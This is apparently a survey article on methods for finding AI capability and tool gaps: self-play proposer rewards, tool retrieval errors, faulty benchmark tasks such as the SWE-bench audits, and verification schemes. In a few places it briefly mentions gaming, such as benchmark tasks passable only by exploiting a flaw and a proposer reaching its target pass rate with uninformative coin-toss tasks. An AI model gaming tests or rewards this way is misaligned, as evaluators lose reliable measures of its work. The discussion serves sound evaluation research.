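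Bao and colleagues found that notes the mentor wrote while testing a 0.6-billion-parameter model helped a 9-billion-parameter model as much as notes from testing the larger model itself (41.3% against 41.0%). They attribute this to weak models failing in more ways, which gives the mentor a wider range of failures to write about. A gap finder could use a weak model to collect many candidate tasks with little compute before trying them on a strong one.

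The average difference between reference and solver fell from 0.48 to 0.17 in the first 50 training steps. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that the notes were repairing the solver's weaknesses, but the average alone can't rule out that the mentor was running out of new kinds of tasks to propose. The researchers try to prevent this by penalising the mentor for exploring parts of the apps it has recently visited.

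### Why many rewards ignore unsolved tasks

Most trained proposers instead write practice tasks for the solver. Their reward usually depends on the solver's pass rate, p, and is often highest when p is about 0.5.

To see why, give each attempt a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is p. Squaring the scores changes nothing, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the average squared score is also p. The variance, which measures how much the attempts differ, is the average square minus the square of the average:

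p − p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

The last term is a square, so it can only reduce the total. The variance is therefore largest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1.

Variance in the solver's scores matters because common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, encouraging those that score above the group's average and discouraging those below it. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and the solver learns nothing from the task.

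Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, base the proposer's reward directly on this variance. The solver attempts each question eight times, and if v is the variance of the scores, the reward is exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02). Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, use a simpler formula, 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, which also peaks when the solver's success rate, p, is one half. A third approach sets the reward to 1 − p, which favours harder tasks, but gives no reward for tasks the solver never solves. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this as a common choice and cites Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which a model learns from its own programming tasks. *Search Self-play* (2025) uses 1 − p even for tasks the solver never solves.

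These are the rewards for a well-formed task, calculated from the formulas:

| Reward | Never solved | Solved 1 time in 8 | Solved half the time | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 minus twice the distance of p from 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02), with v = p(1 − p) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 − p, except 0 if never solved | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |
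| 1 − p | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |

The "Never solved" column matters most for finding gaps, and only the last reward is high there. A proposer trained on any of the other rewards learns to avoid the tasks that belong on a list of capability gaps.

Moving the reward's peak toward harder tasks still doesn't reward the proposer for tasks that the solver never passes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers the more general reward pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, where p is the solver's pass rate. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives a/p = b/(1 − p), so the peak is at p = a/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 9, the reward is highest for tasks that the solver passes one time in ten. But as long as a is greater than zero, the reward is zero at p = 0.

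It makes sense to leave these tasks out of training because they teach the solver nothing and are hard to tell apart from broken ones. Huang and colleagues warn that a proposer rewarded for difficulty may write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. They therefore keep a task only if the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's reference answer, which also removes most tasks that the solver usually gets wrong. *J-Zero* (2026) adds that rewarding difficulty alone can produce near-duplicate tasks.

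Even for training, a pass rate of one half may not be the best target. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that final accuracy fell by 2% when a system of the Absolute Zero type used the formula that peaks at one half. A proposer can also reach one half without finding the limit of the solver's ability. If it asks the solver to guess a hidden coin toss, the pass rate will stay near one half and the solver will never improve. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* similarly concludes that a sufficiently intelligent proposer has winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

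A reward for finding gaps would have to give credit when the solver fails every attempt, so it would need evidence other than the solver's success that the task is sound. *The Token Games* uses the proposer's own solution as that evidence, and SkillMentor uses the reference model's success. Both work for model gaps. For a tool gap, the evidence would have to come from outside the tool catalogue, for instance from a person who has done the task by other means.

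### Coverage

A proposer can also miss a gap because it never generates the task that would reveal it. A brainstorm like ETOM's returns common categories, so it is unlikely to include a need that only a few accountants or beekeepers have. A proposer that follows failures searches most where it has already found them, so its starting point strongly influences which areas it ends up testing.

Liu and colleagues argue that proposers without outside material stay within the range of what they produced at the start, which is a compressed version of their training data. Their proposer writes questions from passages in a collection of 20,000 documents, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passages. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on a set of mathematics and reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, a larger gain than the methods they tried without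 documents produced. These scores measure how well the solver learned, so they don't directly show that the questions were more varied. The same approach could help find tool gaps if the proposer read job descriptions, support forums or the missing-capability reports that PostHog's tool collects, which all contain needs that a model might not generate on its own.

Using several proposers should help too. Henniger and Poesia labelled the topics of the puzzles in their duels and found that each model tended to write about different topics. GPT-5.5 wrote all 28 puzzles about elliptic-curve cryptography, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote any about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation. Of 3,607 topics, 81% appeared in five puzzles or fewer. With only one of these models as proposer, many of the topics would probably never have come up.

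Proposers can also be rewarded for variety. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a question writer to make image-reading models fail. It found more varied failures than untrained methods did, though the share of valid questions dropped slightly. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a tree search to look for groups of related failures, and reports a much broader range of them than fixed benchmarks reveal. Searches like these need not collapse into a single topic, but comparison with a fixed benchmark is a fairly weak test of variety.

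A more systematic option is to divide up the field first. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), language models split mathematics into 78 capabilities and wrote over 8,500 tasks for them. The system then tests a model on the most informative capabilities and estimates its performance on the rest. With a list like this, anyone can see which of the listed areas haven't been tested. But if the language models left a branch of mathematics off the list, no later step would reveal the omission.

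None of these methods can show that its list of gaps is complete. The most natural sign of completeness would be that the proposer stops finding new tasks, but this didn't happen for Lu and colleagues. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals still passed the novelty filter. Even a rate of zero would have shown only that this scientist could no longer propose new tasks. Lu and colleagues also ran shorter searches from three random starting points, and the tasks covered much the same areas each time. They reasonably take this as evidence that the results are stable, but a proposer with a blind spot would also miss the same things every time.

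Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same method could roughly estimate how many gaps the proposers have missed. Suppose one proposer finds 40 real gaps, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second proposer found half of the first one's gaps. If it also found half of all gaps, there are about 60, and the two proposers together have found 50 of them. The calculation assumes that the proposers search independently, but language models trained on similar text tend to find the same obvious gaps, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Gaps that neither model would ever propose don't affect the calculation.

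## Could an existing tool have been overlooked?

A list of gaps can also be too long because it includes tasks that existing tools could do. Commonly, the search doesn't return the right tool, the tool's description doesn't make clear what it does, or the task needs several tools used together. The tool may also exist outside this catalogue, in which case the catalogue has a real gap, but it would be wrong to claim that no tool can do the task.

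### How often searches find the right tool

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, built a benchmark called ToolRet from more than 30 existing datasets. It has 43,215 tools and 7,615 requests, with each request labelled with the tools it needs. They tested a wide range of search methods, and the best one included every labelled tool in its first ten results only 34% of the time on average. Requests share few words with the descriptions of the tools they need, so a search has to match them by meaning.

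The best average rose to 49% when each request came with an instruction describing the kind of tool to look for. But GPT-4o wrote those instructions to fit the labelled tools. Someone checking for a gap can't write instructions that way, because they don't know whether a suitable tool exists.

ToolRet's scores are somewhat too low, because catalogues contain many near-duplicate tools and the labels usually credit only one of them. In an example from *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a list of historical events for a certain date, and only one of the five tools that can provide it is labelled as correct. Zhu and colleagues split each request into parts and found that 67.9% of the parts had at least one unlabelled equivalent tool. Crediting these equivalents raised a standard ranking score by 5 to 7 points on average. The corrected scores are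 more relevant to gap finding, where any suitable tool disproves the gap. They may still be too low, because the search that Zhu and colleagues used to find equivalents may have missed some.

A search can return the right tool and the model can still fail to recognise it among the results. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026) measured searching and ranking separately on 7,278 tools. A word-matching search returned 54.9% of the right tools in its first 15 results, which a small language model then ranked. Across catalogues of different sizes, the model put a right tool first 70% to 87% of the time when the search had found one. On the full catalogue, about 70% of the failures happened in the search. A better search found 62.5% of the right tools, but the share of requests with a right tool ranked first rose only from 38.8% to 39.7%.

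Sorathiya and colleagues also tried skipping the search and putting the whole catalogue in the prompt. The model picked a right tool 85% of the time with ten tools and 12% of the time with all 7,278, partly because the full list was too long for it. The software cut the list off in alphabetical order, dropping 4,023 tools without warning. A judge working from that prompt would report many false gaps because it couldn't see the existing tools late in the alphabet.

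Searches can do much better than this. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a test on PayPal's live catalogue of 2,000 tools. For 43 of 45 requests (95.6%), the first five results included a suitable tool. Four more requests had no suitable tool in the catalogue. The test is small, and a single company's catalogue probably has fewer confusing duplicates than a pool of 30 datasets. But PayPal's catalogue is close in size to ETOM's 2,375 tools, so ToolRet's low scores may understate how well search would work on ETOM.

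ETOM's easier levels provide more direct evidence, because they use the same catalogue and every request has a tool that can do it. On Level 1, where the request names the platform, the best agent that Dong and colleagues tested chose the right tool 80.66% of the time. On Level 2, where many requests leave the platform out, the best score was 60.20%. GPT-4.1 with the ToolShed design scored 69.91% on Level 1 and 49.02% on Level 2. In each error, an agent missed or passed over a suitable tool. The Level 5 judge has an easier job, since it only has to notice a suitable tool in a list, not choose the best one. Given these scores, though, it probably still misses some.

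For a set as small as Level 5, the judge could skip the search and read the whole catalogue in batches. At 50 tools per batch, the catalogue makes 48 batches, so 91 queries would need 4,368 readings. Sorathiya and colleagues paid $4.48 per 1,000 requests when they put a catalogue in their small model's prompt, which suggests that these readings would cost a few dollars with a similar model. A stronger judge would cost more, but skipping the search would remove the most common source of error in their study.

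### Descriptions that hide what a tool does

A search can only use what someone has written about a tool. Sorathiya and colleagues took 1,000 tools and deleted everything except their names. The search then returned 13.4% of the right tools in its first 15 results. The share rose to 46.7% when a language model expanded each name into a fuller profile, so the missing text caused much of the loss.

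A model can also fail to use an available tool because the tool's description is poor. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) distinguishes two causes of poor descriptions. Some tools behave simply, but their documentation is wrong or missing. Others, such as a search engine whose ranking nobody can fully predict, are hard to describe even for the people who built them.

To test the first kind, Hallinan and colleagues took simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather, and removed or disguised parts of their documentation. In one version, the agents could read what each function did but not what inputs it took. They failed every task because they kept calling the functions with no inputs. The researchers then had a second model read the record of calls and error messages after each attempt and rewrite the description. After about three rounds on average, the success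 rate rose to 86%, compared with 95% when the agents had the full documentation.

A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a gap for each of these tasks, even though the functions worked throughout and the agents could use them once they had figured out the inputs.

Trial and error helped less with tools that are harder to describe. In a chess test, GPT-5 chose among four tools that suggest moves, each best at a different stage of the game. Without documentation, it chose the best tool 23.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Learning from earlier games raised this to 40.1%, compared with 64.4% with full documentation.

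ETOM's procedure is vulnerable to both problems because it never runs a tool and because a group label such as "Manage Git Repositories" can hide an unusual function. Some tool descriptions may also lack detail. The prompt that Dong and colleagues use to write Level 4 tasks has a fallback description that only repeats the names of the tool and its server, which suggests that some tools had no usable description.

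Trying out a weather function to see what it does is harmless, but learning how a payment tool works by trial and error could be expensive.

### Tasks that need several tools

Suppose a customer service worker has a shipment number and wants to know when the customer's refund was completed. In a task from *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026), no single tool can answer this. One tool finds the order from the shipment, the next finds the return request, and others find the internal review, then the refund, then its completion time. A search based on the worker's question is unlikely to return the tool that links a review to a refund, because the question doesn't mention a review.

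The more tools a task needs, the more likely a search is to miss one. If a search finds each tool 85% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all four tools for a four-step task only 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time. Measured rates are lower. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) reran the ToolRet requests in an easier form, searching only the dataset each request came from. For requests that need one tool, the search methods had it in their first ten results 58% to 67% of the time. For requests that need four or more, they had the complete set only 8% to 17% of the time.

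Zhang then tested several designs on AppWorld, where the median request needs six functions out of 456. Most designs returned all the needed functions in their first 16 results for fewer than 10% of requests. The two best did so for 33% and 30%. The first was trained on 90 labelled requests for the same functions, and a gap finder seldom has such data. The second used a language model to explore the catalogue step by step, which took a median of 31 model calls and about five minutes per request. It usually found the function that the request was about but stopped before finding those that supplied its inputs.

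Incomplete search results look very much like tool gaps. Zhang gave an agent 60 AppWorld tasks along with the first 16 results from the trained search. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which the search had found every function it needed, but failed 37 of the other 39. When Zhang supplied the right functions instead, the agent completed 25 of those 37, so at least two-thirds of the failures were not tool gaps.

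Mazhar and colleagues built a method called BRIA to deal with this. Their agent searches for tools again whenever it needs something new, describing the missing step instead of repeating the user's request. When several tools look plausible, the software opens a separate branch for each, and the agent tries them there, compares the results and keeps only the useful ones.

One of their examples shows why the branches help. A user wanted the title and price of a video game bought on a certain date, but didn't say where the records were. An agent without branches looked in a purchase history, found an entry marked "Accessories" and concluded that it couldn't identify the game. BRIA's agent checked two databases in separate branches and found the game in one database's customer records. The first agent treated an unhelpful record as proof that no helpful one existed, and a solver searching for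 a tool can make the same mistake.

BRIA found 57% of the needed tools on 327 retail tasks, compared with 44% for MCP-Zero. That still leaves many tasks incomplete. In a sample of 75, two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, completed every task when they had only the right tools. When they used BRIA with a catalogue of 1,897 tools, they completed 37% and 39%. All of their failures would be false gaps if someone recorded them. (The scoring is strict, though, and an agent that reached the right answer by a different route would also have failed.)

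ETOM's solver is much less likely to find a chain like the one for the refund, because its prompt discourages long chains. The final judge's prompt never mentions combining several specialised tools.

### How many reported gaps would be false?

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposer suggests 100 tasks, of which 80 are covered by existing tools and 20 are real gaps. The search returns the right tool for 85% of the covered tasks, and the judge recognises that tool 90% of the time when the search returns it.

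The check therefore succeeds for 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the covered tasks. The other 23.5%, an average of 18.8 tasks, stay on the list as false gaps. If all 20 real gaps stay on it too, the list has an average of 38.8 entries, and 48% of them are false.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A covered task survives only if both checks miss it, which would happen 0.235 × 0.235 = 5.5% of the time, leaving 4.4 false gaps.

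Now suppose that the second judge reads the same search results as the first. When the search misses a tool, neither judge can recognise it, so 15% of the covered tasks, or 12 tasks, survive however careful the judges are. When the search finds the tool, both judges overlook it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which adds 0.68 of a task.

| Checks | False gaps | Real gaps | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
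| One search and one judge | 18.8 | 20 | 48% |
| Two independent searches, each with its own judge | 4.4 | 20 | 18% |
| One search, with two judges reading its results | 12.7 | 20 | 39% |

Adding more judges to the same search hardly helps. Even with unlimited judges, the 12 tasks that the search missed would remain, so the false share would never fall below 37.5%.

The results depend strongly on the search. If it found the right tool as often as PayPal's search did (95.6% of the time), 36% of the list would still be false after a single check. If it found the tool 62.5% of the time and the judge recognised it 80% of the time, half of the tasks that existing tools cover would stay on the list, and two-thirds of the list would be false.

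They also depend on how many of the proposed tasks are covered. If tools covered 95 of the 100 tasks, with the original error rates, the list would contain about 22 false gaps and five real ones, so 82% of it would be false. As catalogues grow, the same check will therefore produce a larger share of false gaps, unless the proposer moves on to more unusual tasks.

ETOM's two checks are only partly independent. The solver works from group labels and the judge from individual tools, but both rely on the same descriptions, so both can miss a tool with a bad description. Combining a word-matching search with one based on meaning would make the checks more independent. So would asking the people who maintain the servers, since they know what their tools do even when the descriptions are incomplete.

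### General-purpose tools

Even a perfect search of a catalogue leaves open what should count as a solution, because an agent that can write and run code can do many things that no named tool does. In *CAR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes its own tools. When its plan calls for a function it doesn't have, a coding model writes one as a short Python program, which the agent can use in the next step.

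In one example, a user asked whether the area of a circle, rounded up, is a prime number. The circle's radius was the fourth-to-last digit of the 100th Fibonacci number (each number in this sequence is the sum of the two before it). The agent wrote a Fibonacci function, which failed because it called itself too many times. It then wrote a more efficient version and got a radius of 5 and an area of 78.54. Finally, it wrote a function to test for primes and correctly answered that 79 is prime. For this question, a catalogue with no Fibonacci tool has no tool gap if it includes a tool that runs code.

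To test this more widely, Wang and colleagues divided a benchmark's tools into those that only need logic, such as arithmetic, and those that need something from outside, such as weather data, then removed the logic tools. CAR, which can write replacements, scored 11.6 points higher than a ReAct agent that couldn't. CAR also revises its plan after a failure, so the new tools may not explain the whole difference.

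The boundary between the two groups depends partly on permissions. A program can't work out tomorrow's weather on its own, but it could download a forecast if it had internet access. For security, CAR runs its programs in containers with restricted network access, so they can't do some tasks that code could otherwise do. Two testers with the same model and catalogue could therefore reach different verdicts because only one allowed network connections.

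ETOM's catalogue may well include a tool that runs code, since one of the published prompts uses a Python tool as an example. But the solver's direct relevance rule excludes such flexible tools almost by definition, so the rule may have produced some of the 31 gaps.

The rule does keep out far-fetched workflows, though. Without it, a solver could answer the request about the living-room lights by proposing to search the web for an electrician and email them to come and press the switch. Every step uses a real tool, but the user would have to wait some time for the lights to come on.

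The rule and the flexible tools are easier to reconcile if testers keep two lists. The first would contain tasks that no named tool does, which would help a developer decide what to build. A dedicated tool may be worth building even if code could do the job, because it is often faster and more reliable than a program written on the spot. The second would contain only tasks that still fail when the agent may write code and use a browser, and would support claims about what the whole system can't do. To show that a task doesn't belong on the second list, the solver should have to carry out its workflow and complete the task within a stated budget.

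### Smart-home control

A tool that could handle the living-room request might also exist outside the catalogue. Dong and colleagues collected the top 50 servers in each category from glama.ai, a public registry they cite as accessed on 14 July 2025, and then filtered out unsuitable ones. They describe the result as reflecting current trends "rather than exhaustive coverage". They kept 491 servers, from at most 1,500 listings if they started with the same 30 categories that are in the finished catalogue.

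A server for controlling lights could have been missing because it didn't exist yet, was on another site, or ranked below the top 50 in its category on glama.ai. The filters shouldn't have removed it, since they target things like simple calculators and example servers, but GPT-4.1 made the first decision and people reviewed only the borderline cases.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless explain the gap by saying that lights and heating are outside the digital MCP ecosystem. They don't report looking for smart-home servers beyond their own catalogue, so the paper doesn't establish whether any were public in July 2025. Checking the servers' release dates would answer that. The obvious place to look is Home Assistant, a widely used open-source program for controlling household devices. A server for it wouldn't have to support each brand of bulb, because Home Assistant already does.

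If such a server was public by 14 July 2025, the explanation was already wrong when Dong and colleagues wrote it. Even if none was, the explanation was too strong, because the lack of a server would show only that nobody had published one yet.

In either case, "no" can still be the right answer for an agent limited to ETOM's catalogue. But a smart-home server might already exist elsewhere, so a developer would do better to search the current registries before building one to fill the gap.

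The same problem affects the other Level 5 queries about physical devices. Anyone who reuses these queries with a newer or larger catalogue should recheck them all, because adding a single server could turn several correct refusals into mistakes.

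## Could the task itself be at fault?

Some reported gaps are false because the task is faulty, as with the appointment on 30 February. A sound task can also stop working after it is written. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined recorded failures of agents that operate a computer and found that seven of them (4.7%) came from broken tasks. Some tasks relied on search engines that no longer worked or pages that blocked automated visitors. One was impossible on the virtual machine that its makers had released with it.

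Scoring is especially risky when a language model does it. *Veritas* (2026) audited 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that uses a single model as judge. On 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct answer after the auditors reworded it. On 72, it gave different verdicts on identical input.

### Selecting tasks by failure

Even if few of a proposer's tasks are faulty, they can make up much of the list of gaps, because the solver fails nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are faulty, and the solver fails all 50 along with 10% of the 950 sound tasks. Faulty tasks then account for 34% of the 145 failures, though they were only 5% of the tasks proposed.

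The problem gets worse as the solver improves:

| Sound tasks the solver fails | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on faulty tasks | Faulty share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

If f is the share of tasks that are faulty and m is the share of sound tasks that the solver fails, then faulty tasks make up f / (f + (1 − f)m) of the failures. This share approaches 1 as m approaches zero, so a list of failures from a very strong model needs more checking than a list from a weak one.

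Most of the disputed questions in a benchmark can have wrong answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 (91%) had the wrong answer marked as correct. Those 63 were only about 1% of all the questions tested.

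Faulty tasks account for a smaller proportion of failures on harder tasks, where models still have real failures. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) studied 639 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, including 125 that no agent legitimately passed. There was good evidence that 78 of these could be done. Another 14 had reference solutions that didn't work, eight ran into limits of the testing infrastructure, and four could be passed only by exploiting a flaw. Nobody had established that the remaining 21 had a solution. Someone who recorded all 125 as capability gaps would therefore have lacked good grounds for 47 of them.

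### The river-crossing dispute

The best-known dispute over faulty tasks began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes and reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be in the presence of another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones.

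However, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs if the boat holds only three. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on six pairs or more and counted the results as failures. Lawsen added that models got zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but quoted no such answers.

Lawsen also objected to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full list of moves for about 13 disks would exceed the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, when the list was still fairly short. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were cutting long answers short before reaching the limit. When asked for a program that prints the moves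 for 15 disks, several models did very well, although Lawsen ran too few trials to be confident in the result.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed on the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is good evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because a model that was only saving space would stop early rather than make an illegal move. Giving the models the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help much.

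*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on river crossings, using only solvable puzzles. It reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

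Both sides were therefore partly right. The six-pair puzzles were faulty tasks, so failing them is not evidence of a gap. The three-pair puzzle has a solution, so failing it consistently is evidence of a model gap, at least under the conditions of the test. But the gap was only in those models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with that puzzle. For large towers, writing a program and listing every move are different tasks, and a model may be able to do only one of them.

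### OpenAI's audits of coding tasks

Faults in practical tasks are harder to spot than an impossible puzzle, which is easy to identify once someone knows the theorem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports, in which a model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and removing those with faults.

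SWE-bench Verified still contains many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests required code details that the description didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

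In one task, the model has to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a new function, "get_annotation", but the description doesn't mention that name, so a model that fixes the problem but gives its function a different name fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three.

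The 59.4% figure is for tasks that o3 found difficult, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall share would be 16.4%. The actual share is probably somewhat higher, because the audit didn't cover those tasks.

A solver can also pass a faulty task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the software Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. According to GPT-5.2's reasoning, Django's developers had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model had apparently seen this in training. This is a problem for methods like SkillMentor, which treat a stronger model's success as a sign that a task is sound. If the stronger model has memorized the hidden requirement and the solver hasn't, the solver's failure looks like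 a real gap.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

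By then, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some tests accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

The latest revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and kept 642. To find faults, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. This flagged 161 tasks. Separately, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first check had missed. Reading tasks carefully before running them is therefore worthwhile, but it misses faults that appear only when an agent fails.

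### Requiring a solution

When a model writes the tasks, the most direct safeguard is to require a solution with each one. For a task that involves tools, this means running the solution in the solver's own environment and checking that the scoring rule accepts it. A successful run, called a solution certificate, is evidence that the task can be done. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) similarly requires, at minimum, that a known correct solution and the scoring program both run reliably within the benchmark's budget.

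The certificate has to match the conditions of the test. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under security rules of varying strictness, and a strict rule can make a solvable task impossible. The researchers therefore rerun each reference solution under the strictest rules. If a solution no longer passes, they try to write one that complies with those rules.

A certificate works well in the puzzle duels of Henniger and Poesia because a short program defines exactly what counts as correct. It is much weaker for tasks described in ordinary language. Every SWE-bench task comes with a human-written fix that the tests are supposed to accept. The "get_annotation" task has such a fix, but the person who wrote it chose the function's name, which a solver has to guess. A certificate therefore rules out impossible tasks but not underspecified ones or overly strict tests.

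To catch scoring rules that reject correct answers, someone has to test them with correct answers that differ from the reference solution. In the *Veritas* audit, a model reads the scoring program, writes answers to test it and reports suspected defects. A second model sees only the report and the program's source code, and tries to refute the report. This is much like the proposer and solver procedure, except that the models argue about scoring defects instead of capability gaps. In the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the audit confirmed that the scoring of 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

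### An independent verifier

The proposer's own solution may be wrong, so another option is to have a separate model check it. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote mathematics problems for one another. Some of the 19 were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Each wrote 30 problems, for a total of 570. A model first wrote itself a prompt for creating a difficult problem, then used the prompt to write the problem and its answer, and finally made the problem harder. All the other models then tried to solve it.

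If every solver agreed with the proposer's answer, the problem was kept without further checks. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 acted as verifier. It received the problem, the proposer's answer, and the solvers' differing answers with their reasoning, and first decided whether the problem had a single well-defined solution. Problems without one were dropped. For the rest, GPT-5.4 chose the correct answer from those it had received, and its choice replaced the proposer's answer.

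GPT-5.4 excluded 11 of the 570 problems, or 1.9%. But about 39% of the remaining problems were solved correctly by every solver, so they aren't candidates for a list of gaps. Among problems that at least one solver got wrong, the excluded share was roughly 3%.

To test the verifier, Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. When both kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. The researchers checked the two disagreements about answers by hand and found that each model had been wrong once. Taking the majority of three attempts corrected both mistakes.

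The 97.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because exclusions are rare. If the 414 problems included all 11 exclusions, a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 403 of them, or 97.3%. The two models may therefore have disagreed about most of the problems that either one excluded. The agreement on answers is more convincing, though two models can make the same mistake. GPT-5.4 was also one of the contestants and got the highest rating as a solver, so it sometimes chose between its own answer and another model's.

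### Challenging each question

A verifier like this has to judge a whole problem, and problems may eventually become too hard for any person to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks judges to decide only whether a specific alleged error is real. Someone who can't assess a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one step follows from the one before.

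Eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question with an answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. Each question first went through feasibility gating, in which the model due to answer it could claim that the proposer's answer was wrong or that the question was ill-posed. It had to give specific evidence, such as a counterexample or two incompatible readings of the question. The two models could debate the claim for up to five turns each.

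All models not involved in the dispute then vote. If they are unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decide. If the claim is upheld, the question is dropped. If the question survives, the other model answers it, and the proposer can challenge that answer in the same way. An answer counts as correct if no challenge to it succeeds.

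Of the 352 questions, 81 (23%) failed the gating, even though each model had up to five attempts per topic to submit a valid one. All the failures came from the four weakest of the eight models. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question on only 8 of the 44 topics, and Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, on 15. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues excluded so few problems, since their contestants were all fairly recent models. It also suggests that a small proposer needs a stricter filter.

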